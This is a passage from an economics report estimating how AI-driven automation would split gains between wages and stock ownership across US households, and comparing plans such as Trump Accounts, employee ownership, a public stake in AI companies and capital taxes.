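The rows without growth are a worst case. The one with near-full automation is hard to believe, because firms would have little reason to build so many machines if output didn't rise. With enough growth, every group gains on average, but the gains remain extremely unequal. In the last row, the average household in the bottom half gains only $29,400 on top of about $67,000 of labor income, even though the economy is 14 times as large.

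Most families in the poorer half own no stock, so they would receive no part of the $160 or the $29,400.

### Morgan Stanley's comparison of stock and wages

Morgan Stanley's economists compared the stock that households own with what they earn from work. Lichtenberg reports that the top fifth of earners hold $49.8 trillion of stock and earn $8.3 trillion a year from work, so their stock is worth six years of pay. The bottom two fifths hold $1.7 trillion of stock and earn $1.8 trillion a year from work, so their stock is worth a little less than one year of pay.

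The bank calculated that a household in the top group needs its portfolio to rise by 4 percent to offset a 1 percent drop in labor income. That result fits a portfolio that pays out 4 percent of its value a year:

required rise = (percentage wage loss × labor income) ÷ (payout rate × equity)

A 1 percent wage loss would cost the top group $83 billion a year. At a 4 percent payout, the group would need $2.08 trillion of additional stock to replace that income, or 4.2 percent more than it has. The bottom two fifths would lose $18 billion a year and need another $450 billion of stock, or about 26 percent more than they have. The 26 percent is this report's calculation, not a Morgan Stanley figure.

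Both numbers depend on the payout rate and on share prices. At the 3 percent rate used earlier for dividends and buybacks, the top group needs a 5.6 percent rise and the bottom group about 35 percent. If the market fell by 30 percent, the top group would need a rise of about 6 percent from the lower value, even at a 4 percent payout.

Only the part of a 4 percent rise in stocks that automation adds can make up for the wages it takes away. Stocks often gain more than that in a year, but some of that growth would have happened without automation, and families were already counting on it for retirement.

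The group totals also include people who have no wages to lose. Households over 55 hold 79 percent of directly owned stock and mutual funds, according to the same research. A retired couple with a modest income and a large portfolio may be in the bottom two fifths, adding to the group's equity without having any wages at risk. The 26 percent is therefore probably too low for the typical worker in that group who owns stock, and no rise would help a worker who owns none.

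Morgan Stanley found that high earners are more exposed to AI at work. Median pay is $97,000 in the most exposed occupations and $46,000 in the least exposed. Nearly 70 percent of workers in the most exposed jobs have a bachelor's degree, compared with about 10 percent in the least exposed.

Exposure doesn't necessarily mean a pay cut, though. In Apollo's study of wages since 2023, AI exposure slowed real wage growth by 10.7 percentage points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, 5.4 points for the second-lowest and 4 points for the third, with no significant effect on the best-paid quarter. If losses follow that pattern, the wealthiest tenth will bear much less than 30 percent of them, and the gap will be wider than the first table shows.

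### The IMF's model of wages and wealth

Economists at the International Monetary Fund reached a different conclusion about wages. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) built a model of the British economy in which AI narrows wage gaps but widens wealth gaps. They fitted it to survey data from 2016 to 2020 on 28,588 British employees, including their occupations, pay and investments.

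Jobs counted as exposed to AI if they ranked highest for overlap between AI's abilities and the abilities the job needs. These jobs made up 30 percent of all hours worked. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income held exposed jobs, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. In the same data, low earners were the most exposed to older kinds of automation.

The model treats each income percentile as a separate group of workers. Pay in group *z* is

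*w*ᵤ = (1 − *α*ᵤ) × (*η*ᵤ / *l*ᵤ) × *Y*

where the subscript marks the group, *α* is the share of its tasks that machines do, *η* is the weight of its work in the economy, *l* is its labor and *Y* is total output. AI raises *α* most in exposed groups, which lowers their pay, and raises *Y*, which increases everyone's. Suppose machines do 40 percent of a group's tasks and AI raises output by 10.6 percent, as in the main version of the model. If the machines' share stays at 40 percent, the group's pay rises 10.6 percent. If it goes up to 50 percent, pay falls about 8 percent.

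AI also raises demand for capital. Savers supply only part of what firms want, so the return on capital rises, and the gain goes to households that own shares. The model counts defined contribution pensions as capital and defined benefit pensions as safe assets.

Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI would raise capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, the same increase they attribute to automation from 1980 to 2014. The table shows the results. Gini changes are in percentage points, so a rise of 7 points would take a coefficient from 0.70 to 0.77.

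| Version of the model | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 points | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI that replaces tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 points | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI that also complements some workers | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 points | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 points | +20.7% | −0.5% |

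In the main version of the model, high earners' pay falls, but their income from capital rises by more, so their total income rises. If AI can also complement workers, the wage gap barely narrows, because the jobs it helps most are also well paid. Both effects are larger when firms choose how much AI to adopt, since replacing expensive workers saves the most money.

The IMF's main result resembles the US case of a small shift with growth. In both, capital's share rises by about five points and average wages hardly change. If US wage losses also fell mainly on high earners, the row in which the wealthiest tenth bears 40 percent of them would be more accurate, and that group would roughly break even without economic growth.

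The widening of the wealth gap depends partly on the model's assumption that only 10 percent of households can invest in capital. In reality, British workers with pension accounts own some capital, as do more than half of American families. The assumption is less extreme than it sounds for the United States, where the wealthiest tenth owns most of the stock, but it leaves no way for a large group of small owners to gain.

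Workers in the model also can't change occupations or become unemployed, so it gives little information about layoffs. Another reason the wage result is the least certain is that it assumes AI lowers pay in jobs that require abilities AI has, while the Apollo study found the largest losses among the lowest paid.

Rockall and colleagues also tested a 15 percent tax on the cost of capital, with the revenue paid equally to everyone. In the version of the model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, the tax lowered the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and output by 26.9 percent, leaving output about 12 percent below its pre-AI level. A loss that large suggests that firms in the model cut back on capital very sharply when its cost rises, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

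### Errors that spoil these estimates

People making these calculations often confuse rankings by income with rankings by wealth, count a one-time price gain as yearly income, or wrongly assume that ownership stays fixed.

Ranking families by income instead of wealth can reverse the answer. The highest-income tenth of families held about 71 percent of all stock in 2022, by the earlier estimate. In the $1 trillion example, that group would receive about $350 billion after tax, so it would lose overall if it bore more than 35 percent of the wage losses, and it probably earns more than that share of all pay. The wealthiest tenth gains in the same example because it has more stock and less pay at risk.

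Rankings by income and by wealth are easy to mix up because they can give similar numbers. In Morgan Stanley's figures, the top fifth of earners hold 87 percent of directly owned stock and mutual funds, and in the Federal Reserve's, the wealthiest tenth hold 88 percent. The Federal Reserve publishes its accounts by both income and wealth, so the safest method is to use one ranking for both stock and wages.

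Using data from different dates can cause a similar mismatch. The Fed's survey of family finances records income for the year before the interview but wealth at the time of the interview. CBO's latest income data are for 2022. Comparing 2022 wages with 2026 share prices would overstate how much pay stock could replace.

Counting price gains as yearly income leads to much larger mistakes. The $10.7 trillion rise in household stock holdings in the second quarter of 2026 equaled 45 percent of a year's disposable income, according to Liverance. That is about $79,000 per household, but a household can spend it only once, by selling shares. At a 3 percent payout, $79,000 of stock would pay about $2,400 a year, assuming that payouts rise in proportion to share prices.

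Trammell and Patel argue that dividends are the right measure. Share prices could fall while dividends rise, for instance if fast growth pushed up interest rates and investors paid less for future income.

### How ownership changes over time

Assuming that ownership stays fixed is reasonable for a shift that takes a few years. Over decades, it probably understates what the wealthiest would receive, because they save more of their income and can earn higher returns.

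Bayraktar calculates that an extra dollar of stock value from AI leads to about 1.6 cents of spending. In the calculation, one group holds 87.4 percent of stock and spends 0.8 cents of each added dollar, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. Most of the unspent gain stays invested, which adds to the share that the largest owners hold.

A small difference in growth rates has a large effect over a few decades. Suppose the wealthiest tenth starts with 83.6 percent of household stock. If its holdings grow by 6 percent a year and everyone else's by 4 percent, the ratio between the two after *t* years is

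(83.6 / 16.4) × (1.06 / 1.04)^*t*

The wealthiest tenth's share rises to 88 percent after 20 years and 92 percent after 40. Past experience suggests a slower change. The Fed's accounts show the wealthiest tenth's share rising from about 82 to 88 percent since 1989, which corresponds to a growth gap of roughly 1.3 percentage points a year. Part of that rise occurred because savers moved into workplace plans, which that series leaves out. With a gap of 1.3 points, the share would reach 87 percent after 20 years and nearly 90 after 40.

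Wealth has also become more concentrated within the top 1 percent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports from Fed data that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent grew 68 percent. The households in each group change over time, so these figures don't measure the returns earned by a fixed set of rich families. For example, a founder whose company rises sharply in value can enter the top 0.1 percent and raise its total.

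*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates an economy with unequal returns. Each household has its own typical return, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and most of any advantage carries over from one year to the next. A household that earns five points more than average one year can expect to earn about two points more than average ten years later. Without redistribution, the top tenth ends up with about 53 percent of all wealth and the top 1 percent with 24 percent. The actual US shares are about 69 and 32.5 percent, so unequal returns can produce a lot of inequality, but less than the United States has.

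Trammell and Patel expect the effect to become much stronger under full automation. They put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If capital received all income and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. They suggest it could settle at around 0.95, because the assets that benefit from automation are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

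Even the figure of 0.95 is based on the assumption that everyone saves the same proportion of income and earns the same return. If the wealthiest save a larger proportion, their share would keep growing under full automation, because a falling return on capital would no longer hold it back. Today new companies create fortunes for people who didn't start out rich, but Trammell and Patel think this would stop if machines took over the work of entrepreneurs.

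The evidence that the rich save more is stronger than the evidence that they always earn higher returns. Since private firms have generally earned less than listed ones, any advantage in returns probably comes from a few investments, such as early stakes in successful startups. Large owners also give money away, divide it among heirs and sometimes lose it.

Wage losses would still widen the gap in saving, because most families outside the wealthiest tenth buy stock with their pay. If the other nine tenths' holdings grew two percentage points a year more slowly than those of the wealthiest tenth, their share of stock would fall from 16.4 percent to about 12 percent after 20 years. They would then receive 28 percent less of any rise in profits than calculations based on today's shares show.

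## What plans to widen ownership would change

Politicians, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to give more Americans stock, from a $1,000 deposit for each newborn to a national fund worth trillions of dollars. The proposals differ in who pays, whether the new owners can sell, and when the income starts. Most are far too small to change who would receive the profits from automation.

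### Trump Accounts

Congress created Trump Accounts in its 2025 tax law, and they opened on July 4, 2026. Each is a traditional IRA for a child under 18. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each US citizen born from 2025 through 2028 whose parent requests it. Relatives, employers and charities can add money for any child. Under rules the IRS (2026) proposed in August, the money must go into funds that track an index of mainly American companies and charge no more than 0.1 percent a year.

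The child can't normally take money out before the year they turn 18, even if the family is in hardship, according to Fox Business' *'Trump accounts,' explained*. After that, the owner can withdraw for any purpose under the usual IRA rules, which waive the early-withdrawal penalty for some costs, such as college. The first children to get the $1,000 will turn 18 in 2043.

On October 1 the Treasury opened accounts for 60 million children, in addition to the 10 million whose parents had already signed up, according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026). But an adult has to claim the account and ask separately for the $1,000. By early December about 1.7 million children had received it, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). Primack (2026),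 in *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, blames a lack of advertising, the president's unpopularity and a sign-up process with too many steps.

It isn't clear whether poorer families are signing up for Trump Accounts at the same rate as richer ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that 86 percent of participants came from families earning less than $200,000 (Bramwell 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). About 85 percent of all American households earn less than that, so the figure doesn't show that the accounts favor poorer families.

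The accounts held over $9 billion on December 1. About $1.7 billion came from the Treasury's deposits and just over $1 billion from friends and family. Most of the rest probably came from a $6.25 billion gift by the computer executive Michael Dell and his wife Susan, who pledged $250 each to 25 million children in ZIP codes with median incomes below $150,000. Parents had claimed less than 10 percent of the Dells' gift, Primack reports.

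SpaceX has also promised one new share to every active account, and Elon Musk will match it from his own holdings. The two shares are worth about $255 a child, according to Lin (2026), *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*. The company's new shares dilute existing shareholders by about 0.5 percent, and Musk bears nearly half of that dilution because he owns about 45 percent of SpaceX. Families generally have to keep donated stock for five years or until the account's restrictions end, whichever comes first.

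These accounts could raise the ownership rate a lot. More than a quarter of households include a child, so if every child's account held some stock and the Survey of Consumer Finances counted it, the rate might rise from 56 to about 68 percent. But the accounts would hardly change how stock is divided among households. If all of the roughly 14 million children born from 2025 through 2028 got $1,000, the deposits would total $14 billion. If half of that went to the poorer half of households, their share of all household stock would rise by about 0.01 percentage points.

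### A $1,000 deposit after 18 years

If the deposit earns 5 percent a year after inflation and fees, it grows to

$1,000 × 1.05¹⁸ = $2,407.

The $2,407 is 4 percent of a $60,000 yearly wage, or about two weeks' pay. A 3 percent return would give $1,702 and a 7 percent return $3,380. If the 18-year-old keeps the $2,407 invested and it pays out 3 percent a year, the income is $72 a year.

For the account to equal one year's wages when the child turns 18, the deposit at birth would have to be about $24,900. Replacing the wage permanently would take $2 million at that age, or a deposit of around $830,000 at birth. If left until age 65, the original $1,000 would be worth about $23,800 in today's money and would pay around $715 a year.

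The accounts could even widen the wealth gap between children. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and doing so for 18 years would give a child about $140,000 more at the same 5 percent return. A child whose family could not add anything would have $2,407, provided the family had claimed the deposit.

### Stock through an employer

In an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a trust buys the employer's stock for the workers, usually out of company profits, and pays them when they leave or retire. The government gives tax breaks to these companies, so taxpayers bear part of the cost. Freeman (2018) reports that 15.5 million people worked at 9,910 firms with an ESOP or something similar in 2015. The workers' stakes were worth $286 billion, an average of about $18,500 each, and made up about a fifth of the firms' value.

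Freeman argues for employee ownership partly because he thinks it makes companies work better. A British study found that it raised value added per worker by about 2.5 percent. In four rounds of a US survey between 2002 and 2014, the average layoff rate was 2.3 percent among workers with a stake in their employer and 9.9 percent among workers in firms with no employee ownership. But companies that choose employee ownership may already be better run or more stable. Freeman accepts this, and expects smaller benefits at firms that adopt employee ownership only because of new tax breaks.

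He estimated that spreading employee ownership and profit-sharing more widely might add about 5 percent to median income, which would not be enough if automation cut wages. So he also wanted pension funds and government funds to hold more stock on behalf of workers and citizens.

A much larger expansion would change the ownership figures. If workers owned a fifth of every listed company, in proportion to their pay, they would hold $15.5 trillion of stock. The poorer half of households, which earn about a quarter of all pay by this report's earlier guess, would get $3.9 trillion of it. Their share of household stock, counting workplace plans, would rise from 1.2 percent to nearly 6 percent. Existing shareholders would pay for most of this. The estimate overstates the poorer half's gain, because many people in that group work for private firms or governments, or don't work.

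Payroll plans can buy a broad fund instead of the employer's stock. Sweden makes workers put 2.5 percent of their pay into investment funds on top of the state pension, Freeman reports. In the United States, 2.5 percent of the $18 trillion paid to labor would be $450 billion a year, including about $1,670 for the average household in the poorer half. After 20 years at a 5 percent real return, that household would have $55,000, which would pay around $1,650 a year. If the total value of household stock grew 3 percent a year, the poorer half's share of it would reach about 4 percent by then.

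Workers would pay for most of such a plan, because even employer contributions tend to come out of later raises. They would have to wait until retirement for the money, and their purchases would stop if they lost their jobs.

### A public stake in AI companies

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed two plans of very different sizes. In a 2021 essay he suggested that companies above a certain value give a fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, and that the fund distribute cash and company stock to every adult, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that he had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the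 US government* (2026).

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a public wealth fund for every citizen among policy ideas it describes as "early and exploratory". Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June with a bill to give Americans 50 percent of the biggest AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Five percent of that is $42.5 billion, or $315 per household, which would pay $9 a year at a 3 percent payout. The table assumes the leading developers are together worth $3 trillion, which is a guess. It shows what each household would get if everyone held an equal claim.

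| Public stake | Value of the fund | Per household | Yearly income at 3 percent | Rise in the poorer half's share of household stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $150 billion | $1,100 | $33 | 0.1 points |
| 50 percent | $1.5 trillion | $11,100 | $333 | 1 point |

The companies' current investors would bear the cost. Households couldn't sell their claims on a national fund, and the income would start only when the companies paid dividends or the fund sold shares. Congress would still have to decide who gets it. Under current rules, income from stock the government already owns goes back to the government and isn't set aside for any specific use, according to Fortune (2026).

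In a June poll by the research firm Verasight, nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund, InvestmentNews reports. Support was still 64 percent when the pollsters told people that Sanders backed the plan. The pollsters asked about Sanders's 50 percent plan, so the result doesn't show how people feel about Altman's 5 percent proposal.

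Older polls suggest that Americans may prefer ownership to government payments. In a 2017 poll, 52 percent opposed a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, and 48 percent supported it. In a 2016 poll, supporters of employee ownership outnumbered opponents by 72 percentage points among Democrats and 39 among Republicans. Freeman cites both polls but warns that differences in samples and wording make them hard to compare.

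Trammell and Patel suggest a different way to widen ownership of private AI companies, by helping small savers pool their money. For example, governments could let banks invest deposits more freely or make it easier for fast-growing firms to go public. These changes would give small savers access to better investments but wouldn't help families with nothing to invest.

### How large a fund would reach 10 percent

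Suppose a national fund takes over a fraction *f* of household stock from its current owners, in proportion to what they own, and every household gets an equal claim on the fund. The poorer half of households own half the fund and keep the rest of what they had, which was 0.6 percent of household stock outside workplace plans. For them to own 10 percent,

0.5 × *f* + 0.006 × (1 − *f*) = 0.10

so *f* is 0.19. Out of $64.6 trillion of household stock, the fund would need $12.3 trillion, or $91,000 per household. If it bought the stock from foreigners instead, total household stock would grow and the fund would need about $15.2 trillion.

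Norway's fund, the largest in the world, has $2.1 trillion, according to The Fulcrum. The American fund would have to be six times as large as Norway's and worth almost 300 times as much as a 5 percent stake in OpenAI.

At a 3 percent payout, each household would receive about $2,700 a year from existing profits. In the earlier example, where automation moves $1 trillion from wages to the profits of listed companies, a 10 percent share would also give the average household in the poorer half about $730 after tax. Together, the two would cover most of its $3,700 in lost wages, while the $730 alone would cover about a fifth. For the added profits alone to make up for the lost wages, the poorer half would need 51 percent of household stock, about what equal ownership would give them.

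Borrowing the $12.3 trillion at a real interest rate of 2 percent would cost $246 billion a year in interest, leaving $123 billion of the fund's $369 billion annual payout to share.

Of these proposals, only Altman's 2021 plan is on the right scale. If it covered all listed companies, they would issue about $1.9 trillion of new shares in the first year, or $14,400 per household. The poorer half's share would reach 10 percent after about eight years if nobody sold. Current owners would lose half their return if stocks returned 5 percent a year, because the yearly levy is 2.5 percent.

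### The "AI homestead"

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes an "AI homestead" policy in *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* The policy is named after the 19th-century law that gave settlers public land. Workers would get professional licenses valid in every state, vouchers for AI training, and insurance against losing a job to automation. Small businesses that use AI would get tax breaks. Large cloud companies would have to give local schools and entrepreneurs cheap access to computing power in return for major federal permits and support.

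Very little of the CSIS plan would give families stock. New ventures with federal support and enough AI in their business would have to give workers equity, but many of those workers would probably be well-paid engineers. CSIS also wants people to have legal rights to the economic value of their data, but sets no price on it. Families couldn't sell most of the benefits, and would receive income from them only when someone found a better job or built a business.

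The plan might still help by reducing wage losses. One percent of labor income is about $670 a year for the average household in the poorer half, nearly as much as the $730 in added profits that a $12.3 trillion fund would bring. But CSIS doesn't estimate how much the plan's training would raise pay, so it is hard to know whether even a 1 percent gain is realistic.

The next table compares the plans. Its last column starts from the 1.2 percent of household stock that the poorer half of households owns, including stock held through workplace plans.

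| Plan | Who pays | Can the owner sell? | When income starts | Change in the poorer half's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for children born 2025–28 | Taxpayers | From age 18 | 2043 at the earliest | +0.01 points |
| Workers own a fifth of listed companies | Shareholders and taxpayers | Usually on leaving or retiring | Usually on leaving or retiring | +4.5 points |
| 2.5% of pay into stock for 20 years | Workers | At retirement | At retirement | +3 points |
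| 5% of leading AI companies | Their investors | No | When the fund pays out | +0.1 points |
| 50% of leading AI companies | Their investors | No | When the fund pays out | +1 point |
| 2.5% share levy for eight years | All shareholders | Yes, for the stock | First year | +8 points |
| AI homestead | Taxpayers and cloud companies | Mostly nothing to sell | With better work | About 0 |

### Objections to spreading ownership

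People who lose their jobs may sell their stock, and they are more likely to do so in a recession, when prices are low. A plan can prevent this by locking the account, but then a family can't use the stock to pay its rent. A national fund avoids the problem if it pays a yearly dividend and gives nobody a right to sell. Alaska has done this since the 1980s with oil money. Its yearly payments to each resident have ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008. A study that Freeman cites found that the payments had no effect on employment, though more people worked part-time.

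Employee ownership has a different weakness. If automation ruins a company, its workers lose both their jobs and the savings they hold in its stock. Freeman cites an estimate that workers should hold at most 10 to 15 percent of their assets in their own employer. He replies that many ESOP companies also offer a separate 401(k), and that lower layoff rates may make a somewhat larger stake safe. This is fairly convincing for ordinary recessions, but not for a call center whose customers switch to software, because loyal and productive staff can't save a company that has lost its customers.

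A $12.3 trillion fund would also make the government a leading shareholder in companies that it regulates and buys from. Officials could use its votes to protect favored firms or punish critics. One solution is to give the fund shares with few or no votes. For example, the SpaceX gift dilutes the other shareholders' ownership by 0.5 percent but their voting power by only 0.1 percent. But politicians would still control the payouts. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed half of the money for that year's dividend to reduce a budget deficit.

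Timing is the hardest problem for small accounts. A child born in 2025 can't withdraw money from a Trump Account until 2043, and most of the shift from wages to profits might have happened by then. People who own stock before profits rise do get the gains, which supporters can cite as the reason to buy early, but the gains on $1,000 would be small. If automation doubled the account's value on top of its normal growth, the 18-year-old would have about $4,800, or a month's wages.

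### Taxing capital instead

The main alternative is for the government to leave ownership as it is, tax capital income and pay the money out to households. In the $1 trillion example, the poorer half of households lose an average of $3,620 each, or $244 billion in total. A tax of about 24 percent on the added profits, collected from the companies, would cover that loss and would also fall on foreign shareholders. Compensating the next 40 percent of households as well would require a tax of about 62 percent.

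Payments funded by taxes could start within months, and families with no stock would get them like everyone else. This is a strong argument for taxes over ownership plans, most of which take decades to produce much income. But taxes also have drawbacks, including the lower investment and wages that Albrecht warns about.

Trammell and Patel also favor taxes, but they would go further than taxing income. They argue that under full automation, a high, progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They prefer to redistribute capital itself, because otherwise a few people would still control the machines and, through them, much of the political power. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would distort the economy less, but they think ownership would still end up completely concentrated.

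They expect redistribution to become easier in one way, because the government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to reward hard work. They also favor taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had expected to spend but didn't live long enough to use, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. But taxing capital would reduce growth more than it does now, since growth would come mainly from building more machines.

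The biggest difficulty is that capital can move abroad. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade with a 5 percent return, but after only a year with a 100 percent return. Automation would also let factories run in places with few workers, and perhaps at sea or in space, where no country can easily tax them.

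That is why Trammell and Patel want a global tax, though they admit it would be hard to achieve. Today other countries can punish a tax haven without much harm to themselves, because most havens have small economies. Under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world and ignore its threats. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make it easier to monitor and enforce agreements, but they call this hope tenuous.

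The argument is weaker for the next decade or two, when factories and data centers will still need workers, power grids and customers nearby. Share levies also have the same problem as taxes, because a company could move its headquarters to avoid handing over 2.5 percent of its value each year.

Land and natural resources can't move, so a government can tax them without driving them away. Trammell and Patel think this tax base is too small to cap inequality under full automation, because owners of natural resources receive at most about 5 percent of the world's income. It could be enough for a smaller shift. If these owners also receive 5 percent of income in the United States, they get about $1.65 trillion a year, and a 38 percent tax on that income would replace the average losses of the bottom nine tenths of households in the $1 trillion example.
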